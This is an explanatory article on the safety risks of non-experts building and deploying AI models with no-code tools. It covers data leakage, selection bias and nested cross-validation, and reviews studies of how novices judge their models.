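# Safety risks when non-experts build and deploy AI models with no-code tools

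## Building models without code, and the errors that can follow

No-code AI tools let people build or adapt an AI model, or an app around one, without writing code. The user uploads a file and clicks through a few screens, or types a description of what the result should do. An AI model is a program that has learned a pattern from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Building one used to require programming skills and knowledge of machine learning, the study of how programs learn from data. Now a nurse, a teacher or a shop owner can build one in an afternoon and use it to make predictions about real people the same day.

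A faulty model is a safety risk because it usually keeps producing sensible-looking answers, whereas a conventional program tends to crash or print nonsense when it breaks. The model may also score very well on the tool's own test, and a builder with no training in machine learning has little else to go on. If the score is wrong, the harm often falls on other people, such as a patient whose appointment the clinic gave to someone else.

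### What non-experts build

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the oldest kind of no-code model building. The software chooses, trains and tunes a predictive model from the user's data. The data are usually a table, and the model learns to fill in one column for new rows. Google offers AutoML for tables and images on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and Google Cloud's *AutoML training overview* says users can build high-quality models "with minimal effort and machine learning expertise". Microsoft includes AutoML in its Azure Machine Learning studio. The documentation for Domino's *AutoML Studio* says the tool is for "data scientists and domain experts" and can produce a production-ready model in minutes.

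Other builders fine-tune a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task. For example, a clinic might train a general chatbot on 500 of the clinic's past replies to patients so that the chatbot drafts new ones in the same style. Unsloth Studio, a free program still in beta in late 2026, lets users fine-tune more than 500 open models without writing code. Open models are those whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. The program automatically turns PDFs and spreadsheets into training data, and it runs on the user's own computer or on a free Google service. AMD (2026), the chip maker, says that training a Qwen3.5 model with Unsloth requires 3 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many ordinary gaming computers have.

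Chatbot makers also put their models through safety training, which teaches a language model to behave acceptably and refuse harmful requests, such as a patient's request for help forging a prescription. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that safety training set, and it can weaken these refusals even when the new data are harmless. In Unsloth's usual workflow, the user chats with the trained model and compares it with the original before exporting it. This comparison would reveal a wrong tone in the clinic's letters, but the user would miss a lost refusal unless they thought to make a harmful request.

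The newest kind of no-code building needs no training data. The user describes an app or a chatbot ("a page where patients can rebook, with an assistant that answers questions"), and a language model writes the code, sets up the database and publishes the result. Lovable and Replit are two well-known services that do this. The app still runs on code, which the user mostly can't read, so the typical mistakes are software mistakes, such as a database that strangers can open.

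Hosted products in this field do not last long. OpenAI notified developers on June 3, 2026 that it was deprecating Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling AI agents, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to a notice that a customer posted under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, but models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Anyone who wants to fine-tune after that will need another company's service or an open model.

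### A clinic predicts missed appointments

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. DataRobot, an AutoML vendor, markets such a predictor for "practice management staff" and suggests ranking patients by risk and perhaps double-booking the riskiest slots. The manager exports 10,000 past appointments from the scheduling software. Each row lists one appointment's booking date, visit date and doctor, the patient's age, whether the patient came, and whatever else the software records.

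The following steps come from *Hello tabular data*, a Google Cloud tutorial for beginners that uses a bank's records. The manager uploads the file, names the column to predict, sets a limit on training time and clicks a button to start training. She can also click a button to count missing values, but this is optional. If she doesn't select input columns, the tool uses every column except the one to be predicted. An hour or more later, she gets an email saying that the model is ready.

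Meanwhile, the software has split the rows into three sets. By default, it does this at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, according to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*. The model learns from the training data, here 8,000 appointments. The software uses the validation data, another 1,000 appointments, to compare candidate models and select the one that does best. The test data are the last 1,000 appointments, which are not used for training or selection, so they can be used to estimate how the model will do on new cases, such as next month's patients. After computing the test score, the software trains a final version on all 10,000 rows, and that version goes live. The score therefore comes from a similar but probably slightly weaker model, and no old appointments remain for testing the live one.

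Deploying the model takes about five more minutes. The manager creates an endpoint, an address where the booking system can send a row of data and get a prediction back. The deployment part of Google Cloud's *Hello tabular data* has the reader turn off model monitoring, the service that checks a live model for problems. Turning it off is reasonable in a demonstration but would be bad practice in a clinic.

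Some of the choices along this path belong to the software and some to the manager. Others get settled without anyone having considered them.

| Question | Who settles it |
| --- | --- |
| Which algorithm, with which settings? | The tool, by trial on the validation data |
| Which rows go into the test data? | The tool, at random, unless the user overrides it |
| Which records to upload, and which column to predict? | The manager |
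| Would the clinic know each column's value before the visit? | Nobody, unless the manager thinks to ask |
| Do one patient's visits sit in both training and test data? | Nobody |
| Will next year's patients behave like last year's? | Nobody |
| How many false alarms are acceptable, and what happens to a flagged patient? | Nobody, until the first double-booked patient complains |

Including the wrong column in the training data can make a model useless. Suppose a clinic wants to predict missed appointments, and its scheduling software has a column for the fee charged after a missed visit. Only patients who stayed away have a fee recorded, so the model learns to rely almost entirely on that column. Its test score is close to perfect because the test rows contain the fee too. For upcoming appointments, however, the column is always blank, and the model predicts that everyone will attend. This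 error, called data leakage, occurs when a model receives information in training that it should not have, which makes its test score too high.

The vendors' own teaching material contains a real case. Google's tutorial and Microsoft's no-code tutorial both use records of a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns to predict which customers will take out a term deposit. One column gives the length of the last call in seconds, which the bank learns only when the call is over and it already knows the customer's answer. The dataset's own description, reproduced in R Documentation's *bank*, warns that the column "should be discarded if the intention is to have a realistic predictive model". That warning accompanies the fuller version of the data, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the files, defines the column the same way for the shorter version that Microsoft uses.

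In Microsoft's tutorial, readers remove the day-of-the-week column but keep call length. They then see a chart in which call length has the most influence on the predictions, and they deploy the model. Google's readers see a similar chart and are invited to enter a much longer call and watch the prediction change. Both tutorials are meant to teach the interface, and there is no need to suppose that a bank ever used the resulting models. Still, a beginner who finishes either one has built a leaking model and received a green success message, even though the chart showed evidence of the leak.

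A patient with twelve past appointments will probably have some in the training data and some in the test data, so a model can score well by learning her habits. That score is fine if the clinic only wants predictions about patients it already knows, but it is too optimistic for new patients. Google Cloud therefore advises users to keep all of one person's rows in a single split.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, the clinic might start sending text reminders in March, and the forgetful patients the model learned from would then turn up. The COVID-19 pandemic changed conditions for clinics everywhere at once, which is why Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues studied missed children's appointments from both periods in *Prediction of Pediatric No-Show Rates Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.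 A random split can't reveal distribution shift over time because it mixes old and new appointments in every subset of the data. Google recommends its default split only for data that are unchanging over time, relatively balanced between outcomes, and distributed like the data the model will meet in use. The clinic's data are not balanced and quite possibly fail the other two conditions. According to the same documentation, if the manager marks the visit date as the time column, the software will test on the most recent appointments, but she has to know that she needs this.

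Missed appointments are also rare, which makes scores hard to interpret. HealthDay's *Model developed for predicting missed appointments in primary care* describes a study of 1,118,236 appointments, of which patients missed 6.9 percent. Google requires a table to have at least 1,000 rows. At that size, the test data contain 100 appointments, about seven of them missed, so a single lucky guess raises the share of missed appointments caught by 14 percentage points.

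The best model in that study had an area under the curve of 0.852, meaning it had an 85.2 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen missed appointment as riskier than a randomly chosen other one. A coin toss would score 0.5. Medical Economics (2025), a trade magazine for doctors, misreported the figure as "85.2% accuracy" at identifying missed visits. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, and a model that predicted no missed visits would be right for about 93 percent of these appointments while catching none of the missed ones. A clinic manager reading a results screen could also confuse the two measures.

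### Coding skill and machine-learning knowledge

None of the clinic's errors is a coding error. The fee column would have done the same damage if the manager had hired a capable web developer to write the system in Python, because knowing how to code doesn't mean knowing machine learning. A non-expert here means a person without formal training in machine learning, who may well be a programmer or a specialist in another field. In *CoAutoML*, Starkova and Howley (2026) criticize earlier research on "non-experts" for mostly studying people with some programming or machine-learning experience and overlooking those with neither.

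Training does not remove the problem either. Lones (2021) wrote *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* for academic researchers who already understand the basic techniques, and he starts from the premise that mistakes in machine learning practice are common. An expert is more likely than a novice to build a sound model, but the right comparison is with real experts, who also make mistakes.

No-code tools automate some good machine-learning practice. According to Microsoft, its own software penalises over-complicated models and caps their size, which stops them from memorising their training rows. If the user switches it on, the software also runs cross-validation, which repeats training and checking on different subsets of the data so that the result does not depend on one lucky split. The user must still gather enough data, drop needless columns and prevent leakage. Microsoft calls leakage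 "an easy mistake to miss" and says the usual sign of it is abnormally high accuracy, which a beginner can mistake for success.

The split between visible and hidden choices is partly deliberate. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025) argue in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation* that a tool for novices should show only the settings that fundamentally change the model and draw on the user's knowledge of the subject, such as the input columns and the goal. The tool should do everything else automatically after one click, including dividing the data into training and test sets. This seems right for most settings, since a clinic manager has nothing useful to contribute on learning rates. But the division of the data is a worse choice to hide, because it should depend on whether the clinic cares about new patients or old ones and on what changed in March, which the manager knows and the software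 does not.

### The case for wider access

That same knowledge is the best argument for these tools. The manager knows when the fee column gets filled in, while a hired data scientist would have to ask and might not think to. Thys and colleagues give as examples a professor who wants to grade open-ended answers automatically and a chemist who wants to simulate reactions. Starkova and Howley add teachers, journalists and citizen scientists with problems in their own communities. They want these people to be able to tell the software what they need directly, relying less on data scientists as intermediaries.

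A small clinic was never going to pay for a custom model, so the realistic alternative to the manager's predictor is a rule of thumb ("phone everyone who missed their last visit") or nothing. A mediocre model that prompts a few extra reminder calls may be better than either. The same model could easily be worse than nothing if the clinic used it to double-book slots, though that risk depends more on how the prediction is used than on who built the model. Local tools also suit people who handle medical records, because a tool like Unsloth Studio can run entirely offline and patients' letters need never leave the building.

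The number of non-experts who build models with no-code tools is less clear than the marketing implies. Thys and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that AutoML users are still mainly expert data scientists. Being hard to use no longer explains much of that, at least with a tool designed for beginners. In their own experiment, all 24 participants trained a working text classifier, including the eight who had never trained a model before, though they had more trouble recognising what was wrong with a model.

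## Studies of people who build models without training

People without training in machine learning tend to judge a model by a single number, according to Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*. They interviewed 14 people who had no degree in machine learning, AI, statistics or mathematics and were building models for their own purposes. These included a botanist who wanted to monitor her plants' health and an artist who made wearable robots. The researchers also interviewed 10 professional data scientists whom some of the non-experts had hired as consultants, and collected 98 survey responses from other self-described non-experts.

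Almost all the non-experts saw percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and most considered the work finished once the accuracy was good enough. By that standard, the clinic could deploy a model that never predicts a missed visit. Nobody mentioned overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training data and then does worse on new cases. Some deployed their models once the accuracy "looked good", unaware that a high figure could hide problems. None of the 14 interviewees expressed doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did.

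The consultants spent up to two months working out what a model should predict and whether it was worth building. They expected problems, so they put checks between the steps (for example, not training at all if too many values were missing) and monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks after deployment. This is the closest the study comes to comparing non-experts with experts, but the consultants were describing their own good habits, and the two groups did not do the same task.

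When a model did badly, most non-experts' only remedy was to add more data. They also kept adding input columns as long as the score improved. No one in the interviews or the survey had ever removed or simplified a column to fix a model. Yang and colleagues don't discuss leakage, but this habit would make it hard to fix, because the usual fix is to delete the leaking column. A leaking column, such as the clinic's missed-visit fee, improves the score more than any legitimate one.

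Most of the people studied could program, and only one of the 98 survey respondents had no programming skills. That person built a model with Excel and Weka, a free program with a graphical interface. The other non-experts mostly preferred to work in a code editor, while the consultants preferred drag-and-drop tools. The non-experts liked code because they could copy working examples from the web, including the original programmer's data preparation and evaluation steps. The study is therefore about missing knowledge of machine learning, and it can't show whether working without code helps or hurts.

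The paper's evidence on overfitting is also weaker than it looks. The survey centred on one open question, which asked people to describe a recent project in detail. Some may have checked for overfitting without mentioning it, so the omission doesn't show that they were unaware of it. The interviews are stronger evidence because the researchers discussed the projects at length and none of the interviewees expressed doubt. But the paper doesn't report how many flawed models people deployed or any tests of those models on new data.

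Some of the projects didn't need much checking. One man trained a model to recognise sounds in his home, such as the ding of the microwave. It worked only in his home, but he didn't want to use it anywhere else.

### Test cases as a substitute for statistics

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called test-driven machine teaching, based on the software development practice of writing tests before the program. The user first chooses example cases and gives the right answer for each. The tool warns about gaps in the selection, such as having only positive examples, and then recommends input columns and algorithms. After training, it shows the model's prediction for each case next to the user's answer. This is meant to help people who can't interpret a statistical score see when the model gets a familiar case wrong.

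In the clinic, this method could expose the problem with the fee column, but only if the manager limits her cases to what the clinic would know before the visit. If she copies a missed appointment from last month's records, including the fee, the leaking model will get it right. If she describes an appointment next week, the fee will be blank, so the model will predict that the patient will come. She will then see the model fail on any case where she expects a missed visit.

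Test cases are also poorly suited to uncertain outcomes, such as whether a patient will miss an appointment. A patient with a 30 percent risk of missing an appointment will probably come, so a model can estimate her risk perfectly and still seem wrong if she doesn't. Test cases work better for identifying flower species or crop types, which have definite answers.

Yang and colleagues only described this design. Starkova and Howley built it eight years later, in a tool with a chat assistant, a panel that leads the user through the steps and a diagram for the test cases. They tried it on 16 novices, 13 of whom had little or no coding experience. Each person received a ready-made dataset and a task, such as predicting house prices, identifying iris species or predicting students' grades.

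Before using the tool, the participants filled in a form that asked for the details an existing AutoML system requires, including the measure for evaluating the model. None of them named a correct measure, though the question was partly a test of vocabulary. For house prices, the expected answer was root mean squared error, which measures how far the predictions typically miss. One participant suggested "a difference of how close it is to an expected average", which is muddled but close to the right idea. Still, someone who can't name a measure will have trouble noticing that a tool has chosen a bad one.

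With the new tool, the median time from uploading the data to having a first model was 9 minutes and 50 seconds. A system error stopped one participant from finishing. The participants' median rating of their confidence that they could do machine learning tasks with the tool on their own was 6 out of 7. Their median rating of how well they understood the AI's decisions was only 3.

Few participants wrote more than the required two test cases, which are too few to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The four people who correctly set up the student-grade task built models that were right only 39 percent of the time on average. Someone testing such a model on two unrelated cases would see a perfect result about 15 percent of the time. Starkova and Howley count it as a success that novices could produce working models at all, and they did not intend the models' scores as a benchmark. The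 published averages don't show whether the people with the weak models were among the confident ones.

Three participants thought that the test cases were the training data. One of them worried that the model would not be trustworthy without many more, which would have been a reasonable concern if the cases had been training data. Another participant wanted to create cases by clicking on rows of the dataset instead of retyping them, and Starkova and Howley are considering a feature that adds an example from the data automatically. This would save typing but could defeat the purpose of testing, because the model may have trained on those rows.

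One participant was asked to build a model that predicted a letter grade but set the tool to predict a numerical exam score instead. The resulting model's predictions were off by 17.25 points on average. This participant was one of the three with some or substantial coding experience, so that experience did not prevent the error.

The step most likely to prevent leakage is the one where the tool displays its assumptions about what each column means and lets the user correct them. Most participants read these assumptions carefully, but four tended to skip them. Skipping did no harm in this study because the columns were easy to understand and the researchers had not planted a leak. The assistant ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026, and a newer assistant might flag a suspicious column without the user's help.

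### Better plans, but not better choices of method

A newer experiment did include planted leaks. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to imagine that they worked in a hospital's stroke unit and had to plan a model to predict strokes. The participants were beginners, but most were technical. On average, they had almost four years of programming experience and a year and a half of machine learning experience. They saw an excerpt and a summary of a public stroke dataset to which the researchers had added several flaws.

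| Planted flaw | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| 100 rows copied exactly | The same patient can end up in both the training and the test data |
| Age groups listed beside exact ages | The model gets the same information twice |
| Body mass index blank for 200 stroke patients but filled in for everyone without a stroke | A blank value reveals the stroke |
| A column for survival three months after the stroke, filled in only for stroke patients | Any value at all reveals the stroke |

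The survival column reveals the answer in the same way as the clinic's fee column. The problem with body mass index is harder to catch, because it is a sensible predictor of stroke and only the pattern of missing values reveals the answer.

For the first half hour, the participants ordered the steps of a machine learning project and answered six questions about specific methods, such as how to split the data and which measure to use. They could use any help they liked, including ChatGPT. Then they received mlguide, a tool that ranks methods for a described problem using rules drawn from the research literature, and could revise their answers.

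The average score for choosing and ordering the steps in their plans rose from 5.67 to 7.78, on a scale that awarded up to two points for each correct step and subtracted points for wrong or missing ones. Their scores on the questions about specific methods did not improve significantly, and neither did their confidence. A beginner with such a tool could therefore plan to split the data and still split it the wrong way. The plans of the more experienced participants improved the most, which is discouraging if the aim is to help people like the clinic manager.

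All participants worked first without mlguide and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from having another half hour and a second look at the task. Detjen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A comparison group given the extra time without mlguide would have shown whether this was the case.

The lack of improvement on methods is also uncertain, because the sample was small. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect a small effect of 0.3 standard deviations. By the usual formula for comparing the same people before and after, it takes about 90 people to detect that effect 80 percent of the time. With 18 people, the effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be detected that often. The guidance may have taught participants something modest about methods that the experiment was too small to detect.

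The same people then tried AI Sandbox, a no-code tool by the same team, and Google Colab, a website for writing and running Python code. They found the no-code tool more stimulating but the workload about the same, at 4.7 and 4.4 on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared the experience of using the tools but did not assess whether the resulting models were sound. AI Sandbox makes users split the data before the other modelling steps, which prevents some kinds of leakage even if users don't understand them. It would not prevent leakage from the survival column, which reveals the answer however the rows are divided.

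### AutoML users at work

People who use AutoML in their jobs are often more suspicious of it, but most of them know a lot about machine learning. In *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 workplace users who had an average of five years' experience in machine learning. Only two had no formal training in it. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed another 19 users, who had between 2 and 16 years of experience.

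These users often found faults by comparing the tool's results with other results. A healthcare data scientist told Xin and colleagues that a tool had reported 94 percent accuracy, but the model was far less accurate when the team tried it. They eventually went back to building models by hand. An insurance worker told Sun and colleagues that her company compares AutoML's credit scores with those of its previous model and suspects a problem if they differ too much. The clinic manager has no previous model to compare against, and probably no colleague who could build a second one.

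A data scientist at a travel company said his tool detected leakage only when a column had something "like a 99.99% correlation" with the answer. A non-expert might well rely on such a check. At that threshold, it could miss the clinic's fee column if the receptionist sometimes waived the fee, even though the column would still ruin the model. This is one user's account of one tool, from interviews that ended in March 2020, and current tools may be better. But it shows why the absence of a warning is poor evidence that a dataset is free of leakage.

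Some interviewees saw the tools' ease of use as a danger. One of the two untrained users in Xin and colleagues' study said his trust in an AutoML model "depends on the person who used Auto-ML". Sun and colleagues report that users with less expertise relied more on what the platform offered and were less likely to devise their own checks, and they warn that such users may trust the tools too much. Several of their interviewees worried about using AutoML in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. Those who worked in healthcare tended to avoid it, but a clinic manager who has never seen one of these models fail has less reason to do so.

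The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they miss people who tried AutoML, trusted a misleading score and never found out.

### Nobody has watched non-experts fine-tune a chatbot

All of this evidence concerns predictive models or plans for them. Recent preprints seem to include no study in which researchers watched non-experts fine-tune a language model and counted the problems they missed. That is a large gap, because free programs now let anyone do this. Nobody knows, for example, how many people would test whether their chatbot still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning.

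The closest studies come from classrooms. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a pilot in which students trained a small language model and afterwards tended to attribute its behaviour more to its training data. In *Participatory AI* (2025), students label sentences from literature they know, for example by sentiment, and their teacher leads them through testing and improving a language model. Both suggest that hands-on training can teach people where a model's behaviour comes from. Neither examines people who adapt a chatbot on their own and then give it to patients or customers.

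A third study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), followed a development team rather than untrained users. The team wanted to fine-tune a chatbot on good teaching practice but had too few expert dialogues, so it expanded the data artificially. It lacked the time to check the expanded data directly, so it looked only at the chatbot's answers after fine-tuning. If a team with a project manager and access to experts skips that check, a shop owner working alone will probably skip it too, but this is a guess.

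### How much small studies can prove

A small sample can establish that a problem exists, and a unanimous result can show roughly how common it is. None of Starkova and Howley's 16 novices named a correct measure. If they had been a random sample, one could be 95 percent confident that at most about 17 percent of similar people could name one. The single participant who built the wrong kind of model is much weaker evidence of how common that mistake is, since the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 30 percent. None of these studies drew a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. Yang and colleagues found many of their respondents on message boards for machine learning hobbyists, who are probably keener than most people and may know more.

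The lack of expert control groups is a bigger problem. Trained researchers also publish models with leaks, so without trained people doing the same task, nobody can say how many of the errors came from a lack of training. Two other studies compare tools instead of people. *DuetML* (2024) gave people with no AI experience nearly the same model-building software with and without help from AI agents. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) had the same participants work with a language model and with ordinary programming. Such designs can show whether a tool helps its users, but not how far those users remain behind an expert.

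The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the altered stroke data to 100 non-experts and 100 data scientists, have them all use the same no-code tool, and ask each person whether their model was ready for patients. They could then test every approved model on clean data that no participant had seen. For chatbots, both groups could fine-tune the same model on harmless data, and the researchers could count how many people in each group tested their model with a harmful request before publishing it.

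## Test scores that are too high

Researchers can measure how misleading a beginner's test score is likely to be without recruiting any beginners. They analyse part of a dataset the way a beginner would, then compare the resulting score with the model's performance on rows left out of the analysis. Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) did this with ten public datasets in *EASYCLASSIFIER*. They were testing their own product, a free no-code tool that asks the user multiple-choice questions and then compares several classifiers (models that sort cases into groups). However, they have published the benchmark's code and data so that anyone can rerun it.

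The datasets cover subjects from diabetes to voter turnout and have between 149 and 2,523 rows. An eleventh dataset contains 300 rows of random numbers with random labels, so it has no real pattern to learn. The researchers randomly split each dataset in half three times. Each time, they compared seven classifiers on the first half and used the second half to measure how well the best one performed on new data.

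They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages a model gets right in each group. A model that predicts every patient will come is right about 100 percent of those who come and 0 percent of those who don't, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

"Common practice" in the benchmark means using all the rows to prepare the data, comparing the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, and reporting the best one's score. Each fifth of the rows was used once for testing.

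| Reported score | Faults it contains | Average overstatement, ten real datasets | Score on random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common practice | Leakage in data preparation, selection bias | 2.9 points | 52.9% |
| Winner's score after leak-free preparation | Selection bias | 2.5 points | 55.6% |
| Nested cross-validation, EasyClassifier's default for small data | Neither | 0.7 points | 48.8% |

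Selection bias here means the overstatement that comes from picking the model with the best score and then reporting that same score. Removing the leakage lowered the average overstatement only from 2.9 to 2.5 points, so most of it came from selection bias.

An overstatement of 2.9 points would rarely change a decision, but that is an average, and the overstatement varied widely between datasets. On the handwritten digits, the winner's score after leak-free preparation matched its result on the untouched half. On a dataset of 183 births used to predict low birth weight, the score from common practice was 63.8 percent, which was 9.9 points too high. The model seemed almost 14 points better than guessing but was only about 4 points better. Without this dataset, the average overstatement would be about 2.1 points.

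### Why the winner's score is too high

In the random-label example, each half of the dataset has 150 rows. The classifier has nothing to learn, so it gets each row right with a probability of one half. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 150, or about 4.1 percentage points. A single classifier will therefore often score about 46 or 54 percent.

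If seven worthless classifiers had independent scores, the best score would average about 1.35 standard errors above 50 percent. With a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, that is 55.5 percent, close to the 55.6 percent the benchmark measured.

The close match between the formula and the measured figure is partly luck. Classifiers trained on the same rows tend to make some of the same mistakes, so their scores are closer together and the winner's advantage is smaller. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best would average only 53.9 percent. The formula is therefore best used as a rough upper estimate. The measured figure is also an average over just three splits and could easily have been 1.5 points higher or lower. Picking a winner by common practice on the same random data gave a score of 52.9 percent.

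The bias shrinks as the data grow, because quadrupling the number of rows halves the standard error. But when an outcome is rare, the bias can stay large even in a large dataset. Suppose the clinic manager compares seven worthless models on 1,000 appointments, 69 of them missed. Half of the balanced accuracy depends on those 69 appointments, so the standard error is about 3.1 points and the best of the seven could average as much as 54.2 percent. With equal numbers of missed and kept appointments, that figure would be 52.1 percent.

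Google's tool avoids this bias by default because it keeps the test data out of the selection. But the manager can reintroduce the bias by training several versions with different columns and keeping the one with the best test score. The non-experts interviewed in 2018 did much the same, adding columns as long as the score improved.

Independent evidence also suggests that choosing models by their scores matters more than most faults in data preparation. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets. Choosing among models by their scores on the test data raised the area under the curve by 0.040 on average, with increases on 92 percent of the datasets. Training the same kind of model with ten different random starting numbers and keeping the best result added 0.045, even though the ten versions differed only by chance.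 The gain from picking the best of the ten disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows.

Selection bias can also mislead people who are choosing between AutoML tools. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes how easily a system can win an informal benchmark by using the test data to select its models. The winning system's lead collapsed in a rerun that selected models on separate validation data, used the test set once and gave every system equal computing power. The paper attributes 4.8 points of the drop to the change in selection rule and most of the rest to equalizing computing power.

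### Nested cross-validation

The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which scores the whole process of comparing models instead of the one model that won. It sets aside one fifth of the rows, runs the entire comparison on the other four fifths, and tests the winner on the rows it set aside. It repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. If a classifier wins a round by luck, that luck doesn't carry over to its test score, because the test rows had no influence on the choice.

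EasyClassifier's demonstration uses measurements of iris flowers. A neural network won the comparison with a score of 96.65 percent, but the score from nested cross-validation was 95.3 percent. Four different classifiers won across the five rounds, so the choice between them was mostly chance. The tool labels the comparison scores "slightly optimistic, do not report". The label helps beginners, who would otherwise probably report the highest number on the screen.

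Tuning a model can make its error rate look too low, a problem that predates no-code tools. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) created datasets of 40 imaginary patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each. They tried many settings for a classifier and kept those with the lowest error in ordinary cross-validation. The apparent error rate was below 30 percent in 38 percent of the datasets with one type of classifier and in 18.5 percent with another, although the true rate was 50 percent. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the true error.

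Some users can skip nested cross-validation, which makes EasyClassifier's analysis take about six times as long. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Choosing an algorithm with ordinary cross-validation generally worked about as well as choosing with nested cross-validation, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. The clinic manager could therefore use the simpler method to pick a model, as long as she didn't treat the resulting score as a reliable estimate of how well the model performs.

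Nested cross-validation also can't make a small dataset informative. EasyClassifier's final scores were still off by 2.3 points on average, either too high or too low, compared with 3.0 for common practice. In a follow-up, *EASYRESEARCH*, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) tested a second tool of theirs, which predicts numbers and forecasts time series. They scored the number predictions with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. Common practice overstated R² by 2.2 points, while their tool's final score was 1.0 point too low. The tool removed the overstatement but didn't make individual estimates more reliable. Its final score missed the true value by 9.1 points on average, either too high or too low, slightly more than the 8.2 points for common practice.

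The classification benchmark didn't test EasyClassifier's method for datasets of more than 2,000 rows, which sets aside 20 percent of the rows as a test set. Both halves of each dataset also came from the same source, so even an accurate score on the second half might not hold in another hospital or another year.

### How leakage raises a score

Hassanat and Altarawneh imitated a common practice that contains only a mild kind of leakage, and only one of their ten datasets had any missing values to fill in. Other kinds of leakage can do far more damage, so this benchmark doesn't show that leakage hardly matters.

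Preprocessing leakage occurs when the test rows influence how the software prepares the training rows. Suppose some patients' ages are missing and the software fills the gaps with the median age. If it calculates the median before splitting the data, the test patients' ages slightly change the values filled into the training rows. The effect on the test score is usually tiny, because one median contains almost no information about any particular patient and none about who missed an appointment.

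Data preparation that uses the answers is much more harmful. Suppose the software replaces each patient's postcode with the share of appointments that people from that postcode missed. If a postcode has only two appointments and one is in the test data, that appointment's outcome accounts for half of the number the model receives. The model's input then partly reveals the answer it is supposed to predict.

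*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared several such faults on eight datasets with three types of model. It paired each faulty analysis with a correct one that used the same data split, so the difference between their scores measured the fault's effect. The clinic examples below are illustrations. A point means 0.01 in area under the curve (AUC).

| Fault | Clinic example | Average effect on the score |
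| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling columns with all rows | Putting age and waiting time on the same scale before the split | −0.01 points |
| Filling gaps with all rows | Using the median age of all patients | −0.11 points |
| Copying test rows into the training data | Exporting some appointments twice | +1.52 points |
| Choosing columns with all rows | Keeping those that best match attendance | +1.93 points |
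| Replacing categories with outcome rates from all rows | Turning postcodes into shares of missed visits | +2.42 points |

In a version of the test with one type of model, the last fault added 5.87 points when each category had about two rows but only 0.61 points when it had fifty. Roth's much larger study also found that rescaling and similar steps matter very little. It found that choosing columns had a negligible effect on typical datasets, but a larger one when there were many columns for each row.

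Choosing columns is dangerous in those wide datasets because some columns will match the answers by chance. If the software looks for matches in all the rows, it picks columns that also happen to match in the test rows. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with 200 rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers. Choosing the 25 best columns before splitting the data gave an accuracy of 76 percent, when no more than 50 percent could be expected. Hassanat and Altarawneh's second benchmark includes a similar test with 500 random columns. The faulty method gave an R² of 0.27, but the R² on new data was −0.44, which is much worse than always guessing the average.

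Duplicates also raise the score, because the model can memorise the answer for an appointment that is in both the training and the test data. In Sharma's experiment, copied rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual rows, but only 0.65 points for logistic regression, which fits one simple formula to all rows. EasyClassifier removes rows that look like accidental copies, but that wouldn't help if one patient's twelve different appointments were split between the training and test data, or if medical images were split by image instead of by patient.

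A similar problem arises when a series of monthly figures is shuffled before cross-validation, because the model can then learn from months after the one it is predicting. Hassanat and Altarawneh tried this on five random walks, series in which each step is random and the last value is the best forecast. Each time, shuffled cross-validation selected a machine-learning model that predicted later values less accurately than repeating the last known value did.

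The most serious kind of leakage for the clinic is target leakage, in which a column such as the missed-visit fee reveals the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes another example, a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Nested cross-validation doesn't help, because the column reveals the answer in every part of the data.

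The low-birth-weight data have the same problem, since one column gives the baby's weight. Hassanat and Altarawneh removed it before the benchmark because they knew what it meant. EasyClassifier drops identifiers and columns that never vary, but neither rule would exclude birth weight. A user who left it in would probably get a nearly perfect score, even though every step of the procedure was statistically correct.

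### Trained researchers make the same errors

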